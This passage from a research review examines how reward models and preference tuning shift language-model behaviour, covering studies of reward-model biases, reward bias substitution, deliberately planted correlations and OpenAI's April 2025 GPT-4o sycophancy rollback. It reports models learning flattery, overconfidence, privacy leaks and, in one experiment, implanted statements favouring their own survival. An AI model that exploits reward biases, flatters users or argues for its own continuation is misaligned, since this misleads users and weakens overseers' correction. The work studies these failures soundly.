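Here $r$ is the score of a response, $a_i$ is a baseline for the pair it belongs to, $f_k$ is 1 if the response has feature $k$ and 0 if not, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the score the features don't explain. The coefficient $b_k$, called the *feature imprint*, estimates how many points feature $k$ adds when the other labelled features stay the same.

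The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first model to 2.09 in the second. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response with a 2.09-point lead wins 89% of comparisons. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so training on HH reduced this unintended reward, but an eloquent response would still win 69% of comparisons with otherwise equal ones. These are correlations, and a feature that nobody labelled could explain some of them. The labels also varied somewhat with the language model that produced them.

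The second model still scored the response that the human rater had rejected higher in 26% of all pairs. Both models disagreed with the rater in 18% of pairs, and only the second disagreed in another 8%. According to the abstract, the 26% applies to parts of the dataset where GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the raters, but the paper's calculation covers every pair. In a different 26% of pairs, the first model disagreed with the rater and the second agreed.

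The 26% measures how often the reward model disagreed with human labels, not how often a language model trained with this reward would misbehave. Some of that disagreement is probably noise in the ratings rather than error by the reward model. Where both reward models disagreed with the rater and GPT-4 Turbo found a difference between the responses, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater only 34% of the time. Where both reward models agreed with the rater, it agreed 86% of the time. The reward model matches 74% of the human labels, about the rate at which InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another, so it is doing about as well as could be expected.

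Revel and colleagues also had another language model reword 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive a response sounded had a significant effect. For example, when the rejected response became more positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose slightly, by 12%.

### Changing one feature at a time

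Long answers also tend to contain more lists and technical terms, and a regression can struggle to separate the effects of these features. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, addressed this by making pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature. They studied length, list formatting (which they call structure), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, for instance by adding redundant phrases, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because any other changes GPT-4o introduces should appear in both.

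Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote served as the human preference. The researchers tested four public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three commercial language models acting as judges. They counted how often each model preferred the exaggerated version and how often its choice conflicted with the human majority, a rate they call *miscalibration*.

The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists almost as much, and the models conflicted with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted with the human majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Average miscalibration over the five features was 39.4%.

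Sycophancy shows why both numbers are necessary. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the majority's on about 40% of pairs because they chose flattery on different pairs. The commercial judges chose it about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with such a judge could therefore add a preference for flattery that the raters did not have.

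Some of these tendencies were already present, more weakly, in the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response had structure, it was the preferred one 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%, which seems too slight a tilt to explain how strongly the reward models preferred it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models turn small imbalances into much stronger preferences. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

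The researchers then tried to fix the reward models with extra training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither response had a given feature and added it to the rejected one. Retraining on these pairs reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no real loss on a general reward-model benchmark. Nearly all the gain came from vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1). Miscalibration fell by 3.4 points for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

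The result is uneven because every new pair teaches the reward model that the feature is bad, whether or not people like it. This helps with jargon, which the models overvalued, but not with lists, which people often prefer and the models already favoured to a similar degree. To match the correction to the size of the error, a developer has to collect human judgements on the same pairs.

### When a length penalty increases confidence

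Fixing the reward for one feature can also change another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO and a public reward model. In some runs they subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token in the response. They used three settings, no penalty, 4 points per 100 tokens and 8 points per 100 tokens, and repeated each four times. From no penalty to the largest one, the averages changed as follows:

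| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer carried more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. In the runs without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change, not reinforcement learning alone.

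Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. In their explanation, the model can no longer gain reward through length, so training pushes harder on other features that the reward model scores highly, such as a confident tone. A simpler possibility is that hedges take up tokens, so a length penalty favours confident answers even if the reward model doesn't reward confidence. Short answers also leave less room to work something out, which might account for some of the lost accuracy. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but in all of them a penalty on one feature also affects features correlated with it.

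A length penalty might also favour sycophantic responses because they can be shorter, but it made no significant difference to sycophancy in the training experiment. In 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong, responses that took the author's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the prompt.

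Standard tests of reward models miss such effects because they use a fixed set of responses, while the trained model writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a better fixed set wouldn't solve this. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference model. All four have the same reward model, the same correction and identical results on the test responses, even if the tester knows each response's true quality. Training removes the bias cleanly in one case, and in another it improves quality but shifts a second bias. Quality falls in the other two, and in one of them the second bias also shifts.

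They also retested a published method that adjusts rewards for length. Across pooled responses to many prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons four of the five reward models ended up favouring shorter answers. For three of them, the new preference was stronger than the original correlation.

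None of the 30 published correction methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve had reported gains in quality after training or best-of-$N$ selection, but no measurements of a stated set of other features. These methods may still have worked, but a correction for length could have made the model more confident without anyone noticing.

### A bias that comes with good answers

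The verbal tic in the earlier example became more common because it appeared more often in polite answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built a model with this kind of correlation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it wrote either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst responses to each prompt formed a pair.

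In 41% of the pairs GPT-4.1 ranked, only the chosen response contained the word "AI", while only the rejected response contained it in 0.12%. Human raters produced almost the same imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. When two responses were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it did not favour the word itself. The reward model trained on its rankings did learn to favour the word, and scored the version with "AI" higher in 77% of otherwise similar pairs. After PPO or DPO, the share of responses containing the word rose from 19% to 100%.

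Picking the best of 16 responses raised the word's frequency from 11% to 33% when answers with the word were only slightly better than those without it, but did not raise it when they were no better. The same selection method also amplified promotion of brands such as Nike, sexist claims and statements favouring the model's own survival. The researchers had built each of these behaviours into a model in the same way.

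Hahm and colleagues tried replacing the reward model with four public ones that preferred answers without "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. The word still became more common, because the model's better answers contained it. The bias can also spread through the data alone. When they trained two ordinary models with reward models that had learned from the skewed pairs, the word's frequency rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. These increases are much smaller, but these two models had no built-in link between the word and quality.

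Three reward-modelling methods designed to resist such errors also gave poor results. Two of them limited the word's peak frequency to 59% and 67%, but the trained models beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time. The third method's model beat the original more than 90% of the time but used the word in every answer. Collecting fresh pairs in each round eventually slowed the increase in the word's use, because both responses usually contained the word and comparing them no longer rewarded its use. Quality also improved more slowly in that round.

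"Tampering" is a rather strong term, because the experiment doesn't require the model to intend anything. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such strong correlations arise in ordinary training. Weaker correlations seem quite likely, and a developer could look for them by checking which habits are more common in a model's best answers than in its worst.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Raters may reward sycophancy directly, because people often like to hear that they are right. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on prompts containing users' mistaken suggestions. The models gave agreement a higher average score than correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts, but scored correction higher on the majority. Whether training increases sycophancy overall therefore depends on the mix of prompts and the other rewards.

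A change in the rewards seems to have tipped this balance in GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI describes what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It released an updated model on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

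The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thinks the click-based reward probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

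Changing only the weights of two reward signals can make a flattering answer outscore a frank one. Suppose the flattering answer scores one point lower on the main signal and two points higher on user clicks. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and clicks have the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.7 points lower overall. If the main signal has 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, and called its explanation an early assessment, so the exact contribution of the clicks is unknown.

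The company had run many evaluations before the launch:

| Evaluation | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No blocking problem mentioned |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to use | Some testers found it slightly off |
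| A/B test with a small group of users | Clicks, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Deployment test for sycophancy | – | Did not exist |

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI did not explicitly tell its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them worried more about the changes in the model's tone and style.

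The A/B test was a particularly weak check on this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that had just become a reward. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, the reward encourages flattery and the test then counts it as an improvement. The testers' doubts didn't come from these clicks, and they turned out to be right. OpenAI went with the users' reactions instead and later called this the wrong decision.

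OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned an optional trial phase in which volunteers could comment on a model before release. The new tests address a known failure. For failures that nobody has thought to measure, the company still depends on testers noticing that something feels off, and on a willingness to delay a launch in response.

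## Measured changes across behaviour types at successive training stages

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so GPT-4o's good results on other behaviours did not reveal that the model was sycophantic. Measuring several behaviours in the same models shows more of what training changed. Three studies have done this, and two of them also tested the models between SFT and preference tuning.

### Five behaviours after training on general preferences

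Li and colleagues trained three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 pairs from the HH data. PPO and DPO started separately from the same SFT model. The reward model for PPO matched the raters' choices on 69% of pairs that it hadn't seen in training.

| Behaviour | Test | Change from base model to finished model | Stage with most of the change |
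|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to recognise moral wrongs | 983 short descriptions of wrongful acts | 56.8% missed before, 38.3% after PPO, 40.3% after DPO | SFT helped, then PPO or DPO helped further |
| Toxic language | About 1,200 sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations | No clear change | Slight rise after SFT, slight fall after PPO or DPO |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | 1,152 statements about 24 groups | From under 40% to over 80% | SFT |
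| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy down 25% | SFT |
| Leaking private details | 1,800 requests for details marked as private | Leaks up 12% | PPO or DPO |

The figures for truthfulness and privacy are averages over the four models and both methods. They appear to be relative changes, since the 31% improvement Li and colleagues report for ethics is the drop from 56.8% to about 39%.

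Most of the loss of truthfulness and most of the rise in agreement with stereotypes therefore happened before preference tuning. PPO and DPO account for most of the extra privacy leaks and part of the gain in ethics. The two stages aren't entirely separate, though, because SFT used the chosen responses from the preference pairs, and a chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one. In one HH pair, a user asks whether blonde people are really dumb, and the chosen answer begins with the concession that some stereotypes are well founded. SFT makes the whole answer more likely, including that concession.

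Later experiments suggest that preference tuning doesn't generally make models less truthful. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model scored 42.1 on the same truthfulness benchmark after SFT. DPO on four public preference datasets raised the score to between 43.7 and 44.4, while a fifth dataset lowered it to 41.6. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, since the decline they found came mainly from SFT.

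Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, also started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model but added 10,796 safety examples to the general training data. On unfamiliar prompts, DPO gave more factual answers than SFT, and PPO and DPO produced the safest of the models compared. The safety examples probably helped, but the two experiments used different tests, so they can't show how much of the difference in their results comes from the data.

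### What the five tests measured

The tests are fairly crude. In the privacy test, the model receives an instruction that phone numbers are private. The user then lists four people with their phone numbers and asks for one of them. A leak means the model repeats a number the user just supplied. Li and colleagues suggest that helpfulness data made the models follow the user's most recent request more readily, which seems likely. But finding and repeating the right number also takes some skill, so leaks could have risen partly because the models became better at answering questions.

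In the truthfulness test, the model must repeat the correct option from a list. In the paper's example output, the model gives the number of the correct option followed by the text of a wrong one. Small models that make such errors may lose or gain points for reasons unrelated to truthfulness.

All the models answered the stereotype and ethics questions with a yes or a no, so we can check whether a general tendency to say yes explains both scores. Before training, they said yes to fewer than 40% of the stereotypes and 43% of the wrongful acts. After training, the figures were more than 80% and about 61%. A uniform shift towards yes would not produce such different increases, but a shift towards agreeing with the user might, because only the stereotype question asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The ethics test contained no innocent acts, so it can't show whether the models became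 better at telling right from wrong.

Newer models may lean towards yes or no. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested several in English, German and Polish and found that they leaned towards no, whether no meant agreeing or disagreeing. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. The same stereotype test could therefore make one model look prejudiced and another fair because of how readily each says yes.

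Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models because earlier work found that larger models weren't inherently more trustworthy. This finding is weak support because it concerns how models of different sizes behave, not how training changes their behaviour.

### Tracing a change to training examples

Li and colleagues also tried to identify the training examples behind each change. The direct method would be to remove an example, retrain the model and test it again, but doing this for every example would take about 100,000 training runs. They estimated the effects with an *influence function*:

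$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = -\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $z'$ is a test example and $L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each model parameter increases. When the gradients for $z$ and $z'$ point in similar directions, a training step that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers it on $z'$, and the influence is usually negative. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which a small move would greatly increase the loss on the rest of the data.

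The test examples were the model's own answers from before and after a training stage, so the influence estimates how far one training example pushed the model towards its new behaviour. The Hessian of a model with billions of parameters is too large to invert, so Li and colleagues used an approximation called DataInf. Because DataInf is more accurate for small, simple updates, they first replaced each layer's weight change with a much simpler rank-4 matrix. They then reversed the sign of each score, divided it by the largest absolute score and averaged the results over the training data. A positive average means that the data overall pushed the model towards the observed change.

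For the two largest models, the averages roughly match the stages at which the behaviours changed:

| Model and behaviour | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, stereotypes | 0.064 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Pythia-6.9B, privacy leaks | 0.040 | 0.088 | 0.124 |
| Llama-7B, stereotypes | 0.115 | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Llama-7B, privacy leaks | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.074 |

The smaller models are less regular. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the privacy score for DPO is slightly below the one for SFT.

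Dividing by the largest score means that one extreme example can shrink the average for a whole stage, so a higher number in one column doesn't establish a larger effect. The PPO column shows the data's effect on the reward model, because the method can't trace an example's influence through reinforcement learning to the language model. Li and colleagues defend the approach on the grounds that the loss functions are convex, but the theory requires a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, and a loss that is convex in the model's outputs generally doesn't meet that requirement.

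They also picked examples that looked harmful and found the scores mostly agreed with intuition. For instance, a chosen answer that recommended malware for identity theft had a negative score for ethics, meaning it worked against the improvement. But they didn't remove the suspect examples and retrain. The method could help a developer decide which data to inspect first, and retraining on the cleaned data would then show whether the suspicion was right.

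### When comfort replaces advice

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) studies a failure it calls *goal displacement*, in which a response offers reassurance or encouragement in place of the help a user needs. In one of its 230 scenarios, a frightened person has just learned that they have type 1 diabetes, has no insurance and doesn't know how to pay for insulin. A good answer acknowledges the fear and names affordable sources of insulin, while a displaced answer gives several paragraphs of comfort and perhaps a remark that resources exist.

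Raters detect displacement with a *deletion test*. They ignore every sentence that only offers support, then judge what is left. A response gets 0 or 1 if the remainder still works as a complete reply, 2 if it is noticeably thin and 3 if almost nothing remains. An average of 2 or more from two raters counts as displacement. Warmth therefore doesn't raise the score of a response that also contains the advice.

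The scenarios vary in whether they contain an obstacle that makes the obvious answer wrong or insufficient, such as a legal age limit, and in whether the user expresses distress. When there is distress but no obstacle, the user wants to be heard, and the typical failure is offering solutions they didn't ask for. For example, one user is furious that a coworker took credit for an idea and says they don't want advice, so a reply that suggests talking to the manager fails.

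Displacement is a different failure from sycophancy. Two people scored 80 responses for both failures and judged 28 sycophantic and 6 to have displaced the goal, with only 3 in both groups. The two kinds of displacement can also occur separately. DeepSeek-V3, one of 18 models tested, never displaced practical help in scenarios with an obstacle, but it gave unrequested advice in 22.9% of the scenarios that called only for empathy.

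The deletion test fits some scenarios better than others. When a 62-year-old asked how to become an airline pilot, GPT-4o-mini gave a ten-step plan that never mentioned the retirement age of 65, and the response received the worst displacement score. Removing the encouragement would still leave ten steps, so the score seems to reflect the model's failure to mention the obstacle more than any replacement of advice with comfort. The insulin scenario, which combines an obstacle with distress, is closer to the failure that Ariel and Laban describe.

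### The same test before and after DPO

Ariel and Laban ran all the scenarios on three matched checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The table gives the percentage of responses that failed:

| Scenario | Number | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle and distress | 65 | 52.3 | 52.3 | 13.8 |
| Obstacle only | 65 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 65 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
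| Distress only (unrequested problem-solving) | 35 | 91.4 | 31.4 | 34.3 |

When a scenario combined an obstacle with distress, the model failed in 34 of 65 cases both before and after SFT, then in only 9 after DPO. Although the failure rate didn't change during SFT, many individual results did. Ariel and Laban's significance test gives a p-value of 0.85 for the SFT step, which implies that 14 scenarios went from success to failure and 14 went the other way. The model answered each scenario once, with some randomness, so much of this change may be chance.

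DPO did not have the same effect on unrequested problem-solving, where failures went from 11 to 12 out of 35 scenarios. The large drop in failures during SFT overstates the improvement, because the base model often continued the user's text or rambled, and the judges counted this as a failure to offer empathy.

Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2, scored these responses, and GPT-4.1 found displacement considerably more often. As a check, the researchers scored 25 responses from each OLMo-2 checkpoint themselves. By their average scores, 6 base responses, 8 SFT responses and 1 DPO response displaced the goal. These counts support the claim that the improvement came with DPO, but they don't estimate the true rates, because the researchers chose the sample so that GPT-4.1 had flagged about half the responses from each checkpoint.

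Some of the improvement may reflect better writing in general. The SFT model failed in 13.8% of the scenarios with neither an obstacle nor distress, and DPO removed these failures. Ariel and Laban attribute them to incoherent or off-format answers. If such answers caused failures in a similar share of the scenarios with both an obstacle and distress, roughly 25 of the 38.5 points would remain as a more specific improvement. Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar drop, from 46.2% in the base model to 12.3% in the finished one, although that comparison doesn't separate SFT from later training.

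### An improvement that nobody specified

The OLMo-2 result is evidence that preference tuning can also change behaviours its developers did not have in mind. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the developers built the model's preference data with a general pipeline that generates responses and has a language model judge them. They took the pipeline from *Tulu 3* (2024), whose preference data also included pairs aimed at following precise instructions. The displacement benchmark appeared almost two years later.

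The likely explanation is that the judgements covered displacement without naming it. A judge rating helpfulness will tend to prefer an answer that names a source of cheap insulin to one that offers only sympathy. Displacement then covaries negatively with reward, so training makes it rarer. Nobody has checked this in the OLMo-2 data, but applying the deletion test to a sample of chosen and rejected responses would be a fairly simple way to do so.

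The same explanation could apply to the lack of improvement in unrequested problem-solving. A judge that favours substance is unlikely to penalise advice, even when the user didn't want any. But there were only 35 scenarios, so a moderate change in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

Ariel and Laban expected RLHF to encourage displacement, writing in their notes on several scenarios that it rewards supportive framing. In OLMo-2, however, preference tuning sharply reduced displacement. This doesn't refute their expectation about human raters, who may respond to warmth differently from the language models that judged OLMo-2's pairs.

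Behaviours that nobody specified can also get worse. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through the final reinforcement-learning stage. Training only on preference pairs that a GPT model had judged led to less sycophantic agreement than training only on the unjudged pairs that matched a strong model's answer with a weak model's.

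*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines habits that Tülu 3 models picked up from their SFT data. During DPO, some grew stronger and others weakened, but in general they did not disappear. The researchers found no simple rule for predicting these changes, so knowing only that a behaviour was unintended doesn't tell a developer whether DPO will strengthen or weaken it. The researchers suggested looking at which habits the DPO pairs favoured.

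*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a prediction of roughly this kind for reinforcement learning. The developers measured how often a behaviour occurred after SFT, $\pi$, and how much advantage it had under the reward, $g$. Their equation makes the speed of change proportional to

$$g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

This equation has the same form as the covariance approximation for a single behaviour. The developers estimated $\pi$ and $g$ from a few dozen groups of scored responses before reinforcement learning, and fitted the one remaining constant on a single completed run. Across 318 training runs, the gains that a companion equation predicted for each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

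That is a strong result for such a simple model, but the gains concern parts of the reward that the developers designed for particular principles. The correlation therefore doesn't directly test the prediction for behaviours that no one was tracking, and a developer would still have to suspect a behaviour before measuring its $g$.

### Fit to human behaviour

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses human behaviour as its standard. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Each transcript includes the instructions, what the participant saw and how they responded. In one experiment, people see letter strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press one key for a real word and another for an invented one.

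The researchers gave the transcripts to language models and recorded the probability each model assigned to the participant's next response. Their main measure is the negative log-likelihood, which is the average negative logarithm of this probability. Lower values mean a better fit. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, scored 1.557, equivalent to giving each response a probability of about 21%.

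They then compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with versions that had gone through further training. They expressed each gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, so a *d* of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. Positive values in this table mean that the trained models fit human responses less well:

| Comparison with the base model | Average *d* |
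|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.11 |
| Reasoning models | 0.14 |
| Vision models | 0.07 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The average gaps are small, but the base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison. The gap also grew over four generations of Qwen, while the base models improved. Developers changed the data and training methods between generations, so the cause of the trend is unclear.

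Fit worsened in every experimental domain, most of all in psycholinguistics (the study of how people process language) and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models predict language tasks well because they learn from human text, and that reasoning training replaces human shortcuts with correct answers. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the training.

The format of the prompts doesn't explain the gap. The main tests left out the special formatting that chat models normally receive, but adding it made those models' predictions worse. Giving a model the participant's age, education and similar details changed the fit by at most 0.02 in either direction.

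### Is it only that the models became more certain?

Preference tuning tends to make a model's output less varied, and this alone could worsen the fit. Suppose 60% of people choose option A and 40% choose B. A model that assigns these probabilities has a negative log-likelihood of 0.67. If training raises its probability for A to 95%, the negative log-likelihood rises to 1.23. A is the model's most probable answer in both cases, so the share of people whose choice matches that answer stays at 60%.

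Binz and colleagues applied this second measure to experiments with a fixed set of choices. If the trained models had only become more certain, their accuracy should have stayed the same, but it fell, so training must have changed which answers they favoured in some cases. The researchers rule out greater certainty as the sole cause of the loss in likelihood, but it may still account for part of it.

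The training stage that narrows a model's output more can depend on the model's size, even within one model family. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures how many plausible continuations a model has while writing a story. In OLMo-2 7B, SFT reduced this measure by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B version, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

### Less human-like is not always worse

Whether a lower score on Psych-201 counts as a behavioural deviation depends on the model's purpose. People make arithmetic mistakes, misjudge probabilities and are misled by badly worded questions. An assistant that stops copying these errors becomes less human-like and more useful, but the same change is a defect for a researcher who wants to simulate experiment participants. By contrast, leaking a phone number that the developer said to keep private is a failure by the developer's own standard.

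Alignment can also improve a model's predictions of human behaviour when people act as theory recommends. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models on more than 10,000 human decisions in multi-round games such as bargaining and negotiation. Base models predicted these decisions better than the aligned models by nearly ten to one. In such games, people reward cooperation, retaliate and adjust to what has already happened. The aligned models predicted better in the first round, before there was any history to react to, and in one-shot textbook games and choices between lotteries.

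The lottery result is hard to reconcile with Binz and colleagues' finding that every domain showed a loss, since Psych-201 includes many experiments on risky choice. The two studies used different models, tasks and scoring methods. One possible explanation is that Psych-201 contains more tasks in which people learn from a series of outcomes, where their choices may depart further from textbook solutions. Comparing the same model pairs on both sets of lotteries could test this.

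Further training can also make a model more human-like. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model trained on human responses from an earlier, smaller version of the dataset. Its fit on tasks that were new to it improved by an average *d* of 0.28. Training after the base stage therefore doesn't always reduce the fit, but Centaur was trained to imitate participants, so this result doesn't show what preference tuning can do.

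### How far the results can be compared

Each of the three studies tests a model the same way before and after training, so the direction of each change can be compared across them. Li and colleagues' results and the OLMo-2 results can also be compared by stage, though cautiously. SFT accounted for most of the change in stereotypes and truthfulness in Li and colleagues' models, but it did not change the rate of the main form of goal displacement in OLMo-2. However, the two SFT stages used very different data. Li and colleagues' models imitated the responses people preferred in comparisons, while OLMo-2 imitated answers from selected instruction datasets and synthetic data. The later stages also differ, since people judged the HH responses and language models judged OLMo-2's.

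The changes are measured on different scales, so a fall of 38.5 percentage points in displacement is not necessarily bigger than a 25% loss of truthfulness or a *d* of 0.14. Converting them all to one unit wouldn't make them comparable, because each rate depends on how hard the test is. Across Ariel and Laban's 18 models, displacement in scenarios with both an obstacle and distress rose from 3.0% when the obstacle was obvious to 19.3% when it was subtle. A benchmark with a larger share of subtle scenarios would have given a higher displacement rate for the same models.

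The Psych-201 results can't yet be included in the comparison by stage because Binz and colleagues tested only base models and finished ones. SFT, preference tuning and reasoning training could each have caused the loss of fit. The intermediate versions of Olmo 3 are public, and running them on Psych-201 would show at which stage the loss occurs in at least one model family.

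## Biases that leave direct answers and remain in indirect ones

Li and colleagues measured stereotyping by asking models directly whether they agreed with statements about a group. Other tests never name the group and look for differences in how a model treats its members. Tuning often changes the results of these indirect tests much less than it changes direct answers, and several researchers conclude that it hides prejudice without removing it. There is fairly good evidence that the indirect results change less, but the conclusion about hidden prejudice needs a different kind of evidence.

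### Judging speakers by their dialect

Sociolinguists have used the *matched-guise* test since 1960. People hear the same message in two accents or dialects and judge each speaker. Because the message doesn't change, any difference in the judgements should reflect attitudes towards the speakers' groups. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the test to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024) and called their version *matched-guise probing*.

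They used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), each with a translation into Standard American English (SAE). One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation replaces "be" with "am". The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model would continue with "intelligent", "lazy" or another trait. The sentence never mentions race. In the notation of Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, who later used the same method, the association score of a trait $t$ is

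$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t\mid f(x_i))}{p(t\mid f(y_i))}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet, $f$ is the sentence around them and $n$ is the number of pairs. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3% after every AAE tweet and 0.2% after every SAE one, the score is $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. A positive score links the trait with AAE. The researchers average the scores over several sentences, because small changes in wording can affect them.

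Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The traits the models linked most strongly with African American English (AAE) included "dirty", "lazy" and "rude". On average, the linked traits were less favourable than those Americans chose for African Americans in any of a series of surveys that began in 1933. But when the prompt named African Americans, the top traits for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive.

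To estimate the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. The table gives the average favourability of the associated traits, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the change in the first row is statistically significant. The strength of the dialect stereotypes didn't change significantly either (0.153 to 0.187, p = 0.3). Hofmann and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, which this test doesn't support. The gap between direct and indirect answers widened because the direct answers improved. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are separate products, not matched checkpoints, so human feedback may not be the only cause of the difference.

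Dialect also affected simulated decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of SAE speakers. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggest that a general bias against non-standard writing can't explain the stereotypes.

Hofmann and colleagues point out that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would train a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

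### Tuning the same model in several ways

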